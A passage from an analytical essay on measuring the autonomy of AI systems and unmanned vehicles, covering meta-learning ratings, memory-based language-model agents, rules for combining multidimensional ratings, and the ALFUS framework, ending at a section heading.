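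Wang raises a more fundamental objection, that a rating of meta-learning depends heavily on whether a designer puts something in a system's knowledge or in its rules. NARS strictly separates the knowledge it has acquired from the inference rules and control algorithms that operate on it. Experience can change any of the knowledge but can't permanently change the rules. Suppose system A has an inference rule, and system B emulates it with an ordinary statement of the form "if this, then that". Modifying A's rule counts as meta-learning, but modifying B's statement counts only as learning. Wang writes that calling A more autonomous for this reason "sounds unfair".

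For a concrete case, suppose that two robots accept a generalisation, such as that red berries attract snakes, after three confirming observations. In A, the number three is part of a built-in inference rule. B has a more general built-in rule, which is to apply whatever policies are in its memory, and one of those policies is to accept a generalisation after three observations. In the jungle both robots jump to several false conclusions, and both raise the number to five. The argument then runs as follows:

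1. A and B draw the same conclusions from the same experience, both before and after the change.
2. The change alters a built-in rule in A and a stored statement in B.
3. The framework counts a change to a built-in rule as meta-learning and a change to a stored statement as learning.
4. So A gets credit for meta-learning and B does not.
5. But two systems that achieve the same things with the same outside help are equally autonomous.
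6. So the difference in their ratings is not a difference in autonomy.

Wang doesn't state the fifth step, but he needs it to call the rating unfair. The step seems right on any definition of autonomy that concerns what a system does without help, regardless of how it does it.

Even a single machine can get different ratings, because the rating also depends on how the rater describes the system. One rater may treat B's general machinery as its architecture and the policy about three observations as content, and conclude that B has learned. Another may treat the machinery and the policy together as B's learning mechanism, since together they determine how it learns, and conclude that the same event is meta-learning. Software is easy to describe in both ways because a program is also data for whatever runs it, and the 2012 paper gives no rule for choosing between the descriptions.

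Two of the nine architectures, OSCAR and NARS, come close to being a real example. Thórisson and Helgasson rate OSCAR "partial" on meta-learning because its reasoning schemes are fixed but its selection among them adapts. If a scheme has proved unreliable in certain circumstances, OSCAR becomes less likely to draw conclusions from it there. They rate NARS "no" because its learning and control mechanisms are fixed. The version they reviewed could not reason about its own performance, but its designer planned to add this ability. A version with it might store, as an ordinary belief, that a certain kind of conclusion is unreliable in certain circumstances. It could then do much the same as OSCAR, but its learning and control mechanisms would still be fixed, so the stated reason for the "no" would still apply.

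One possible defence is that the authors define meta-learning by its function, whatever part of the system changes. B's new caution about generalisations fits that definition, so B would get credit too, and the third step of the argument would be false. But the authors' ratings follow a different criterion. CLARION gets a "no" despite its self-monitoring module, because that module is itself fixed. The argument therefore undermines the ratings but not the definition.

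The other defence is that B can match one of A's changes but perhaps not all of them. A system that can rewrite any of its rules may be able to adapt to situations that a system confined to editing statements could not handle. If so, structural change is a rough sign of a greater range of adaptation, which is relevant to autonomy. This argument deserves some weight, but the range has to be demonstrated, and in 2012 Ikon Flux had demonstrated little of it. Wang adds that more modifiable parts do not by themselves make a system better, since the modifications also have to be justified.

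Thórisson and Helgasson use neither defence in their published reply. They agree that the degree of self-modification does not directly determine intelligence, but say that their subject is autonomy. That does not answer Wang's example, which was already about autonomy. They never discuss A and B, and they leave a clearer account of the concepts to other papers. They also accept Wang's remark that every system needs an "invariant core", at least if it is to be somewhat predictable. If so, having a fixed core is no reason to rate some architectures below others, since even Ikon Flux runs on processor instructions that it can't rewrite.

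Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that any measurement of agency, a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, depends on a reference frame. The frame includes a boundary around the system and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. For example, a robot that always turns left at a red wall and right at a blue one is adapting if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames to later work.

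*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then depend on someone's perspective and no longer be an objective feature of the system. For comparisons, this worry seems exaggerated. Speed is also relative to a frame, but once we measure from the road, one car is objectively faster than another. A rater could likewise define meta-learning as any lasting improvement in how quickly a system learns new tasks, wherever the system stores that improvement. A and B would then tie. However, nobody could determine the rating from a system's design alone. Someone would have to give the system a series of new tasks and check whether the later ones took fewer attempts.

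### Rating a language-model agent

A language-model agent of 2026 has a lot in common with Wang's system B. The weights of its model, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it. Much of what changes is text that the model reads, such as instructions, plans and notes. *SemaClaw* (2026), for example, describes an agent with a file of lasting knowledge, which a person or the agent itself maintains, and daily logs, which the software writes automatically and keeps for 50 days. The agent decides when to search these notes and how many results to retrieve.

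The 2012 dimensions give roughly these ratings for an agent of this kind, depending on what one counts as the agent:

| Dimension | The model alone | The model with its notes, tools and software |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time operation | Poor in a world that keeps moving | Poor, although the software can keep a schedule |
| Resource management | Little | Some, within limits that people set |
| Learning | None that outlasts a session | Yes |
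| Meta-learning | No | Some, if it can edit the instructions that guide its learning |

The rating for real-time operation is the clearest. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) notes that in coding and most computer use, the environment doesn't change while the model reasons. Many agents are therefore in the same position as Duch's program. *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) tested models on small games, each in a version that waits for the model and a version that keeps running. At the highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra solved 66% of the tasks when the game waited and 9% when it kept running. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57% and 5%. Letting Astra reason more raised its success from 58% to 66% when the game waited, but only from 8% to 9% in real time.

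Slow computers are only part of the explanation. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) tested 12 leading models on 50 dynamic game and web tasks, and the best model succeeded in 44% of attempts when timed by an ordinary clock. Substantial gaps remained when the clock advanced with the amount of text a model produced, which removed the effect of hardware speed. In the 2012 framework's terms, the models' processing is too coarse-grained.

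An agent may have to wait an hour for a test to finish or a day for somebody's reply. The model does no computing during the wait, and a timer in the surrounding software starts it again. The agent as a whole can therefore run for days, even though the model computes only in bursts.

Resource management is less clear. Agents usually have a token budget, which limits how much text they may process (a token is a word or part of a word). An agent that can see how much is left and drops a minor check to finish the main job is managing a resource, but one that the software just cuts off at the limit is not. In *SemaClaw*, the agent chooses what to look up, but a fixed rule deletes the oldest logs. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, the experimenters chose how much the models reasoned. "Some" seems a fair rating, and NARS got the same one in 2012, when users set the initial priorities of its tasks.

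### Where the agent ends

How autonomously an AI system learns depends almost entirely on where the system's boundary is drawn. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) says that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. A toddler with a new toy can try things out, watch another child, follow instructions or imagine what the toy might do, and can switch between these ways of learning. The paper describes an AI model's learning as "outsourced" to human experts, who choose the data, the method and the order of training.

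This is accurate about the weights, but *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) shows that a system can improve considerably if its notes count as part of it. Agents made four attempts at each of 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with about 700 policy documents to search. The weights stayed fixed, but after each attempt an agent with a memory could write down a rule for later use. When it learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without a memory. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, its success rate was 2.6 times as high as without a memory. The authors work for a company that develops the memory system they tested, but the comparison is straightforward, and corrections also helped a stronger model, raising its success rate from about 25% to 40%.

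The agent, together with its notes, counts as learning under the 2012 definition. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, would dispute this. They compare such notes to a diary, which helps only if someone consults it at the right moment. They accept that the model and its notes together can improve a great deal, but argue that the model is no more competent without the notes.

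Xu and colleagues also argue that notes can be an inefficient way to learn. Suppose a task involves combining any two of 100 concepts, which makes 4,950 pairs. A model gets a pair right if the answer is in its notes, and is right at most half the time on the others. To reach 90% accuracy overall, it needs notes on at least 3,960 pairs, or 80% of the total. A model that learned the underlying rule by updating its weights might need far fewer examples. But this argument assumes that the model can't work out the rule from its notes. If it can, and gets 90% of unseen pairs right that way, the disadvantage disappears.

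Notes can also work better than training. In an experiment with an embodied agent, *Externalise the Memory* (2026) found that giving a model access to stored memories raised its success rate by 34 percentage points without changing its weights, and worked much better than training the same material into them. The dispute about whether the agent "really" learns is thus mostly about whether the word applies to the model alone or to the model with its notes. The notes should count as part of the agent if we want to know whether next month's agent will handle a familiar complaint better without a programmer's help, but not if we want to know what it can do after someone deletes them.

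We should then keep the boundary in the same place when we count outside help. In the banking experiment, the agent that received correct solutions had a teacher, so its larger improvement is not evidence of greater independence. The agent that received only a verdict had to work out the lesson itself. Tablan and colleagues also let each model read the other's notes, and both improved. That improvement came from outside the agent, though in a chart of success rates it could look just like the agent's own learning.

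Meta-learning combines the boundary problem with Wang's. Suppose an agent notices that its notes are too vague to be useful and edits its instructions so that it records exact figures. This is meta-learning by function, because the agent has changed how it learns. But it is only a change in content by the structural criterion, because the model is fixed and only the text it reads has changed.

Some systems can change more than their notes. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents in which one part does the task and another modifies the agent. Both parts are in a single program that the agent can edit, so the agent can rewrite the procedure that produces its future modifications. This is a better case for a "yes" than most of the nine architectures offered in 2012. But part of the system is still fixed. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), which builds on this work, a fixed rule selects which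 earlier agent to develop further.

Dupoux and colleagues propose a machine that learns autonomously but has a fixed core. A controller determines when the machine should observe, act or plan, and what it should learn from. The controller stays the same throughout the machine's life and changes only between generations, through a slower process modelled on evolution that uses a measure of success people have designed. Under the criterion that gave CLARION a "no", this machine would also get a "no" for meta-learning, although it is meant to take over the work that engineers now do for it.

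They observe that human researchers, engineers and students currently act as the controller. An agent that helps to train its successor takes over some of that work. If the system being rated is one model with its notes, it has built something else and has not itself learned. If the system is the whole line of models, it has improved its own way of learning. But then the system also includes every human who chose the data or approved the training run, and the rating shows only how independent the developer's whole operation is of everyone outside it.

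## Combining several ratings into one level of autonomy

Once raters agree on the dimensions and the system boundaries, they can draw up a profile for each system. Most people who ask for a comparison, however, want to know which system is more autonomous overall. Some pairs of profiles are enough to answer this. For other pairs, the answer also depends on how much a higher rating on one dimension makes up for a lower rating on another, which the profiles don't show.

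Many everyday words raise the same difficulty. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, call an adjective multidimensional if whether it applies to a thing depends on how that thing stands on several underlying dimensions. "Healthy" is one of their examples. If Suzy has the better heart and Bill has the better joints, nobody can say who is healthier overall without a rule for combining the two. Likewise, if two AI systems each rate higher on a different dimension of autonomy, saying which is more autonomous overall requires a rule for combining the ratings.

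### What the profiles settle by themselves

The most cautious rule ranks system A above system B only if A dominates B, meaning that A is rated at least as high as B on every dimension and higher on at least one. If a framework has n dimensions, and the ratings are a₁, …, aₙ for A and b₁, …, bₙ for B, then A dominates B when aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i and aⱼ > bⱼ for at least one j.

No system dominates itself, and two systems can't dominate each other. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C, because A is at least level with C on every dimension and strictly ahead of C wherever it is strictly ahead of B. Dominance is therefore an order, but only a partial one, because it doesn't rank two systems when each is ahead of the other on some dimension. Such systems are incomparable, which is different from being equally autonomous. If two systems have identical profiles, any improvement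 to one puts it ahead, whereas a small improvement to one of two incomparable systems usually leaves them incomparable.

Dominance needs only an ordinal scale on each dimension and does not require comparing a rating for learning with a rating for real-time operation. It can be applied to the one-word verdicts in the 2012 paper if "some", "limited" and "partial" count as one step between "no" and "yes", and Ymir counts as a "no" for learning because its core does not learn. The nine architectures form 36 pairs. Dominance ranks 18 of them, two pairs tie on every dimension, and 16 are incomparable. Eight of the 18 rankings involve Ikon Flux, which has a "yes" on every dimension but had little evidence behind its ratings. Dominance ranks only ten of the 28 pairs without it.

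NARS dominates CLARION on these verdicts, but the two become incomparable once CLARION gets credit for its self-monitoring module. Finer ratings keep every difference in the coarse ratings and add new ones, so they can make a ranked pair incomparable but can never rank an incomparable pair. Adding dimensions has the same effect. If ratings on different dimensions were unrelated and never tied, dominance would rank one pair in eight with four dimensions and one pair in 512 with ten.

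Dominance assumes that a higher rating on any dimension means more autonomy, other things being equal. More reactiveness isn't always better, though, because a robot that new events can interrupt too easily may never finish anything. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, suggest redefining such a dimension as closeness to the ideal amount. Duch's journal-reading program is a harder case because it has no use for real-time operation. Raters should drop that dimension when they compare programs of its kind.

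Dominance is such a cautious rule that it leaves even very lopsided cases undecided. For example, a series of rovers might all react very slightly more slowly than a reference rover. The first also learns more slowly than the reference rover, but each later one learns a little faster than the one before, and the last learns a thousand times faster than the reference rover. Dominance ranks the first rover below the reference rover but does not rank the last one above it. Most people would call the last rover more autonomous than the reference rover, though they couldn't say where in the series this starts to be true.

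D'Ambrosio and Hedden describe a similar series of people with ever healthier hearts and conclude that such comparisons are vague. In their theory, there can be several acceptable ways to combine the dimensions, and a comparison is definitely true only if it holds under all of them. Dominance leaves nearly every mixed pair unranked, and they doubt that ordinary comparisons do the same.

### What a sum assumes

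A sum ranks every pair, or declares a tie. In its general form it multiplies each rating by a weight and adds the results, so A ranks above B if

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ) > 0.

The formula's result depends on how far apart the ratings are, but ordinal ratings show only their order. Thórisson and Helgasson used the formula with every weight equal to one.

Their marks for Ymir and OSCAR show the assumptions behind the formula. OSCAR totals 9, with 3 marks for real-time operation, 0 for resource management, 4 for learning and 2 for meta-learning. Ymir totals 8, with 7 marks for real-time operation and resource management together (apparently 5 and 2), 1 for learning and 0 for meta-learning. Each architecture leads on two dimensions, so they are incomparable. OSCAR's higher total depends on the size of the steps between marks, on a common unit across dimensions and on the weights.

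Within each dimension, the steps have to be equal. Since the top mark requires strong demonstrated results, reaching it may well be a bigger step than going from 3 to 4. If the top mark were worth 7 instead of 5, every architecture would keep its rank on every dimension, but Ymir would beat OSCAR by 10 to 9. If it were worth 6, they would tie. OSCAR therefore leads only if the last step is less than twice the size of the others. Larroulet Philippi's researcher, who knows only that no step is three times as large as another, could not be sure that OSCAR leads.

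The marks on different dimensions need a common unit, because the sum treats a one-mark lead in learning as equal to a one-mark lead in real-time operation. The zero points don't have to match, since giving every architecture three extra marks on one dimension would leave the differences between them unchanged. But if the raters had marked learning out of ten and doubled all the marks to fit, OSCAR's lead over Ymir would have grown from one mark to four, with no change in the architectures themselves. In measurement terms, a weighted sum needs interval scales with a common unit.

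Hedden and Nebel doubt that people can usually compare amounts across dimensions. They find it nonsensical to compare how courageous someone is with how honest they are, and grades for learning and timing seem no easier to compare. If engineers could convert both grades into the number of times a robot will need rescuing on a specific mission, they would have a common unit, but only for that mission.

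Even with a common unit, somebody has to choose the weights. Giving every dimension the same weight is also a choice, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes that rank countries. The 2012 totals use equal weights even though the authors consider real-time support more critical than meta-learning. Ymir would lead OSCAR if real-time operation had more than 1.5 times the weight of each other dimension, and at double weight it would lead by 13 to 12.

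The paper's ranking doesn't quite follow its totals either. The paper calls CLARION a close second to Ikon Flux, although CLARION ties with LIDA and NARS at 15, and says in the same sentence that CLARION lacks fundamental real-time support. By the paper's stated priorities, NARS has a better claim to second place, since its designer did aim at real-time operation.

In a weighted sum, a surplus on one dimension can offset a deficit on another, according to the OECD handbook. The weights determine how much of one dimension makes up for a lack of another, though people tend to choose them by asking how important each dimension is. With equal weights, five extra marks for learning fully make up for five missing marks for real-time operation. But if the 2012 paper is right that architectures which assume unlimited time can only support toy problems, no amount of learning should make up for a lack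 of real-time operation.

Multiplying the marks would express this better than adding them, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. The five architectures with the lowest totals, from OSCAR down to ACT-R, each have at least one dimension without marks, so they would all score zero. Multiplication also doesn't require a common unit. If one dimension is running time, switching from hours to minutes multiplies every system's product by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. But D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply this rule to ratio scales, such as length and mass, which have a true zero, and plus marks for learning hardly form such a scale.

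Overlapping dimensions also change the effective weights, because anything that two indicators both measure gets the weight of both. The 2012 paper mentions OSCAR's ability to adapt its choice of reasoning schemes under learning, and again as a step towards meta-learning. OSCAR may therefore have earned marks for it twice, and it leads Ymir by only one mark. However, a strong correlation between two ratings does not prove double counting. In the OECD handbook's example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but they may still capture different aspects of how firms adopt technology.

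### Dimensions as voters

It would be convenient to have a rule that needs neither equal steps nor a common unit and still ranks every pair. A theorem about voting shows that any such rule must have some other serious defect. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. D’Ambrosio and Hedden carry the theorem over by putting dimensions in the place of voters. For autonomy, the options are the systems, and the conditions are these:

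- Only order matters. Renumbering the ratings on any dimension, as long as their order stays the same, does not affect the overall ranking.
- The result is a full ranking. It covers every pair, possibly with ties, and contains no cycles.
- The rule works for every possible set of profiles.
- If A is ahead of B on every dimension, A ranks above B overall.
- The overall ranking of A and B depends only on the ratings of A and B, and not on those of any third system.
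- There is no dimension on which a lead always guarantees a lead overall.

With at least three systems and any finite number of dimensions, no rule meets all six conditions. Majority rule can produce a cycle. Suppose three rovers, A, B and C, rank in the order A, B, C for reacting to events, B, C, A for learning, and C, A, B for managing resources. A ranks above B on two of the three dimensions, B above C on two, and C above A on two, so majority rule can't place any of them first.

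Each familiar rule gives up at least one condition, and the choice of rule decides how Ymir and OSCAR compare:

| Rule | Condition it gives up | Ymir and OSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | A full ranking | Incomparable |
| Majority of dimensions | A ranking without cycles | Tied, with two dimensions each |
| Real-time operation first, the rest only to break ties | No dimension that always decides | Ymir ahead |
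| One point for each system beaten on each dimension | No influence from third systems | Tied, but Ymir ahead if Soar takes part |
| Sum of the marks | Only order matters | OSCAR ahead |

When systems get points for the systems they beat, Ymir and OSCAR get two points each if only those two are compared. If Soar's seven marks are five for learning and two for meta-learning, adding it to the comparison gives Ymir four points and OSCAR three, although nothing about Ymir or OSCAR has changed. The sum avoids this problem and meets all the other conditions, but only by using the size of the marks as well as their order, so changing the value of the top mark could reverse the result.

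Ruling out unrealistic profiles may not avoid the theorem. D'Ambrosio and Hedden observe that hardly anyone combines extremely high verbal intelligence with extremely poor spatial reasoning, so a rule for comparing intelligence could perhaps ignore such people. But they add that versions of the theorem still hold under various weaker requirements. Lopsided profiles also occur among cognitive architectures, including Soar.

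The difficulty remains with a panel of raters. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* considers groups whose members each rank the options on several dimensions. It assumes that, within each dimension, all members can place the options along the same line and each member likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Even then, any procedure for combining the rankings that meets conditions like Arrow's makes one dimension dominant.

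### Richer scales and agreed weights

The most obvious solution is better measurement. If the ratings use interval scales and a common unit, weighted sums meet all the remaining conditions. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* similarly concludes that, for human welfare, whether an acceptable rule exists depends on how well each dimension can be measured and whether amounts can be compared across dimensions.

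Engineers will measure some dimensions of autonomy much better than others. They can record a robot's uptime in hours, which form a ratio scale, but may only be able to grade its self-monitoring as poor, fair or good. Hedden and Nebel discuss a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures. It assumes that dimensions with different types of scale are not comparable, and that tiny changes in the ratings should not overturn a clear ranking. Under these and other conditions similar to Arrow's, one group of dimensions settles every comparison, and the others can't even break ties. Engineers could avoid mixing scales by treating the hours as ranks, which discards information, or by turning the grades into numbers, which adds information that nobody has.

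Hedden and Nebel think the theorem takes too strict a view of how measurement limits the ways of combining dimensions, and they question whether the overall ranking must stay the same under every renumbering that the separate scales allow. A judge could state a trade-off directly, for example that a rover which runs for a week and learns well is more autonomous than one which runs for a month and learns poorly. This judgement compares the rovers themselves, so it doesn't depend on whether "well" is scored as a 3 or a 5. Hedden and Nebel don't propose particular trade-offs, and they suspect that no single method suits every concept. Their argument justifies weighing learning against uptime, but a framework for autonomy would still need reasons for how much of one it trades for the other.

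When the weights can't be derived from measurements, people can try to agree on them. In one method from the OECD handbook, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the indicators. The handbook recommends this for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because a longer list puts too much strain on the experts. They will probably think of the points as measures of importance, so it is worth showing them how much of one indicator would make up for a lack of another. For example, an expert who gives learning and real-time operation equal points should be asked whether a robot's five marks for learning really make up for its taking no account of time.

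People are unlikely to agree on exact weights. D'Ambrosio and Hedden argue that dimensions need not count equally, because fairness requires equal treatment of voters but not of dimensions. Infinitely many sets of weights are then possible, and ordinary usage doesn't determine which one to use. There may therefore be no definite answer to whether OSCAR is more autonomous than Ymir, even if everyone accepts their ratings on each dimension.

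### Testing a rough total

The OECD handbook describes a dispute over whether to combine indicators into a single figure. "Aggregators" think that such a figure can capture something real and helps to attract policy makers' attention, while "non-aggregators" would stop at the list of indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. The handbook doesn't try to settle the dispute, but it says that the lack of an objective way to set weights is no reason to reject an index, as long as it is built transparently.

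Brandon Rohrer, one of the commentators to whom Thórisson and Helgasson replied, argued that a number for an architecture's fitness would make it easy to show improvement over time. He had in mind a score from testing the architecture on chosen tasks. A sum of judges' marks is less informative, but it can still summarize a comparison when the gap is large. Few plausible weights would put ACT-R, with 6 marks, above Ikon Flux, with 17. Different weights could much more easily reverse the order of two architectures with 8 and 9 marks.

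Anyone can check how secure such an order is by redoing the calculation under different assumptions. The handbook suggests leaving out indicators one at a time and changing the weights, the scaling and the method of combination, then reporting a range for each rank. For Ymir and OSCAR, some of these changes give the following totals:

| Calculation | Ymir | OSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2012 | 8 | 9 |
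| Learning counts double | 9 | 13 |
| Real-time operation counts double | 13 | 12 |
| Real-time operation and resource management count double | 15 | 12 |
| The top mark is worth 7 instead of 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Meta-learning does not count | 8 | 7 |

Four of the five changes reverse the order. Two of these reversals happen however Ymir's seven marks are divided between real-time operation and resource management. One comes from doubling both of those ratings, and the other from leaving out meta-learning. Leaving out meta-learning isn't extreme, since Thórisson and Helgasson accept that a system could be autonomous without it.

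The systems can also be compared across all possible weights. If every way of dividing the total weight among the four dimensions is equally likely, OSCAR beats Ymir in 58% of cases and loses in the other 42%. OSCAR's lead over Soar depends less on the weights. If Soar has five marks for learning and two for meta-learning, OSCAR comes out ahead in 75% of cases and falls behind only if learning has more than three times the weight of real-time operation.

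Raters can set a range of reasonable weights before they see any totals, then rank two systems only if their order is the same for all weights in that range. This gives a partial order that can rank more pairs than dominance does. For example, dominance on the marks does not rank OSCAR and Soar, but raters who agree that learning deserves less than three times the weight of real-time operation can place OSCAR above Soar. OSCAR and Ymir stay unranked if the range includes both equal weights and a double weight for real-time operation.

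A ranking that passes this test is robust to the choice of weights, but it can still be misleading if the dimensions were badly chosen. A total also hides the ratings on each dimension, so the handbook recommends making sure that every index can be broken down into its components. For example, Soar and AKIRA both have seven marks, but only AKIRA has any for resource management. An engineer who wanted to improve either system would need to see its marks on each dimension.

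## Autonomy relative to a mission, an environment and human help

A large unmanned ground vehicle can cross a wide ditch that stops a small one, and the small one can cross a bridge that is too narrow for the large one, so which of them gets further without help depends on the route. A profile or a total doesn't show this, because it describes a system as if it were equally autonomous everywhere. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, ask whether either vehicle deserves the higher rating, and suspect that evaluators can only compare autonomy within a context. On this view, a system has a level of autonomy only for a particular task in a particular setting.

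ALFUS is a detailed attempt to turn this idea into a rating method, though simpler scales already existed. The standards institute NIST hosted its first workshop in July 2003, where practitioners from more than 20 US government organisations presented their needs. The working group wanted one framework for unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submersibles, and had met 17 times by the end of 2007.

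### Scales with a single line of levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known of these scales in 1978, in a report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. The scale's ten levels describe how a person and a computer share a decision. In the version people usually quote, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full list of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 to level 9 it acts first and informs the person afterward. It always does so at level 7, but only if asked at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

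These levels apply to one decision at a time. A drone might be at level 10 for keeping its balance and level 5 for landing. The levels also don't measure how difficult the decision is, so a thermostat that switches the heating on without informing anyone would rank near the top.

Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory proposed a scale for unmanned aircraft in *Metrics, Schmetrics!* (2002). At level 0 a pilot flies the aircraft remotely, and at level 1 it carries out a preplanned mission. By level 4 it adapts to faults and unexpected events. From level 5 upwards the scale covers coordination within groups of aircraft, and then how much of the battlefield they understand. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question*, the laboratory's team took its metrics from the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a military model of how people make decisions in combat.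 An unmanned combat helicopter programme used the levels to specify autonomy, according to workshop notes from NIST. The Pentagon's science advisers later recommended abandoning such levels.

Clough's scale is specific to one mission, combat alongside other aircraft. A survey drone that flew alone over the Arctic for a month and revised its own plans could hardly get past level 4, because the next level requires other aircraft. This is reasonable for an air force, but it makes a drone's level depend on its job as well as on how much help it needs.

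### The three axes of ALFUS

Huang and colleagues use the washing machine, also an example in Thórisson and Helgasson (2012), to show why a scale of human help is not enough. A washing machine needs no human help during a wash cycle, but its task and surroundings are very simple. ALFUS therefore has three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. The working group called the combination "contextual autonomous capability". At its first workshop, the group used "level of autonomy" for all three axes together, but it later restricted the term to human independence, with the other two axes as context. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008), the volume of definitions, uses this narrower meaning.

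The metrics for mission complexity form four groups. Tasking includes how many subtasks and decisions the mission involves and how many kinds of knowledge it needs, such as maps, images or cultural values. Collaboration ranges from none to joint work by teams that understand the purpose of the mission. Planning covers how much of the mission a system can perform without a plan made in advance, and how well its own plans compare with an operator's. Situation awareness is how far a system's understanding of its surroundings extends in space and into the future. Even a mission for one vehicle can be complex, for example if the vehicle has to identify one person in a large city.

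The central metric for environmental complexity is the solution ratio:

solution ratio = number of choices the robot can make ÷ number of choices that meet the objective

In the middle of a flat, empty field, every move is acceptable and the ratio is 1. If a robot can head in eight directions and only two lead towards its goal, the ratio is 4. If none do, the ratio is infinite. The ratio does not measure how hard the right choice is to carry out. A railway track and a tunnel through rubble can both have a ratio of 1, so Huang and colleagues add grades of difficulty. For example, a bridge only 5% wider than the vehicle is "highly restrictive". Other metrics concern how the environment changes and how many of its features the system can recognise.

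Two metrics for human independence are percentages: the share of mission time that operators spend interacting with the system, and the share of the plan that people make in advance. Others are ordered steps. For example, operators may control individual motors, set a route or only assign the mission. Similarly, a system may let people decide what to communicate, or it may find the right people and negotiate with them. Operator workload is another metric, but the group had not settled how to measure it. Sheridan's scale, which others had used for autonomy as a whole, was also a candidate metric for this axis.

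The 2012 objection that ALFUS leaves out learning is correct for this version, because the group was still discussing whether to include learning in its definition of autonomy.

### From task scores to levels

Raters first choose the relevant metrics and break the mission down into tasks and subtasks. They score the lowest-level tasks on each metric, combine the scores for each task, and then combine tasks until they reach the whole mission. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a reconnaissance vehicle has to move to a position at a safe distance. This task scores 6 on one metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. Its combined score is

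(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2 = 7.8.

An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. Dividing by 2 can produce scores above the maximum of 10, because a task with 10 on both metrics would get 11. Huang and colleagues leave open whether weights should add up to a fixed number. Elsewhere they allow only weights of 0 and 1 until the group has agreed on guidelines, but their own example uses other weights.

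They also accept that averaging the scores is sometimes the wrong method. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly probably can't carry out complex tactics, however well it scores for tactics. In that case they would use the lower of the perception and tactics scores.

Each axis has summary levels from 0 to 10 for people who need a short description. On the human independence axis, level 0 is remote control. Operators interact with the system 66 to 95% of the time at levels 1 to 3, 36 to 65% at levels 4 to 6, and 6 to 35% at levels 7 to 9. At level 10, their involvement approaches zero.

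The group generally considered a single index for all three axes too simple. According to workshop notes that NIST published, managers preferred one number, as in "my vehicle is a 5", while developers resisted. A draft method in an appendix to the framework rates each axis from 0 to 3 and adds the ratings, so level 6 can come from 2 + 2 + 2 or from 3 + 3 + 0. If the zero is for human independence, a vehicle that people control remotely on a hard mission in difficult terrain gets the same level as one rated 2 on every axis. The total therefore partly measures how demanding the job is, regardless of who does the work.

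### One vehicle in two terrains

Suppose that a small tracked vehicle has to travel to a bridge, find a good vantage point and send back photographs. It does this once across open grassland and once through streets full of rubble. If each level between 1 and 9 covers an equal part of its band, ten percentage points of operator time, the ratings for human independence are as follows:

| Task | Operator time in grassland | Level in grassland | Operator time in rubble | Level in rubble |
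|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to the bridge | 2 of 20 minutes | 9 | 64 of 80 minutes | 2 |
| Find a vantage point | 3 of 10 minutes | 7 | 5 of 10 minutes | 5 |
| Photograph and report | 2 of 10 minutes | 8 | 2 of 10 minutes | 8 |
| Average of the three levels | | 8 | | 5 |
| Whole mission, rated directly | 7 of 40 minutes | 8 | 71 of 100 minutes | 3 |

Huang and colleagues allow raters either to average the tasks or to rate the whole mission directly, and say that the choice needs more study. The two methods give the same level in grassland, but in rubble the average is 5 and the direct rating is 3, because the average gives ten minutes of photography as much weight as 80 minutes of travel. The direct rating is better for planning the operator's day. For sending the vehicle where there is no radio link, the relevant rating is the 2 for travel, since the vehicle has to reach the site before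 it can take any photographs.

The other two axes need more guesswork. If all eight headings are acceptable in grassland but only one is in rubble, the solution ratio is 1 in grassland and 8 in rubble. ALFUS has no agreed rule for converting these ratios into levels, so suppose the raters set environmental complexity at 2 in grassland and 7 in rubble, and give the mission a 4 in both. The three levels then add up to 14 in grassland, and in rubble to 16 with the averaged rating for human independence or 14 with the direct one. The vehicle is clearly less independent in rubble, yet its total rises or stays the same. Huang and colleagues ask whether such totals mean anything, using the profiles (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6), which all add up to 15, but they don't answer the question.

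The separate ratings are more useful because they show that the vehicle mostly drives itself over open ground but needs a driver in rubble, and that it handles photography equally well in both.

With the solution ratio, improving a vehicle can lower its rating for environmental complexity. If better tracks let the vehicle take four of the eight headings through the rubble instead of one, the ratio falls from 8 to 2 and the same street counts as simpler. Raters could avoid this by calculating the ratio for a fixed reference vehicle. They would also need a rule for dead ends, since a place with no acceptable heading has an infinite ratio, which makes any sum over the route infinite.

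### What the working group left open

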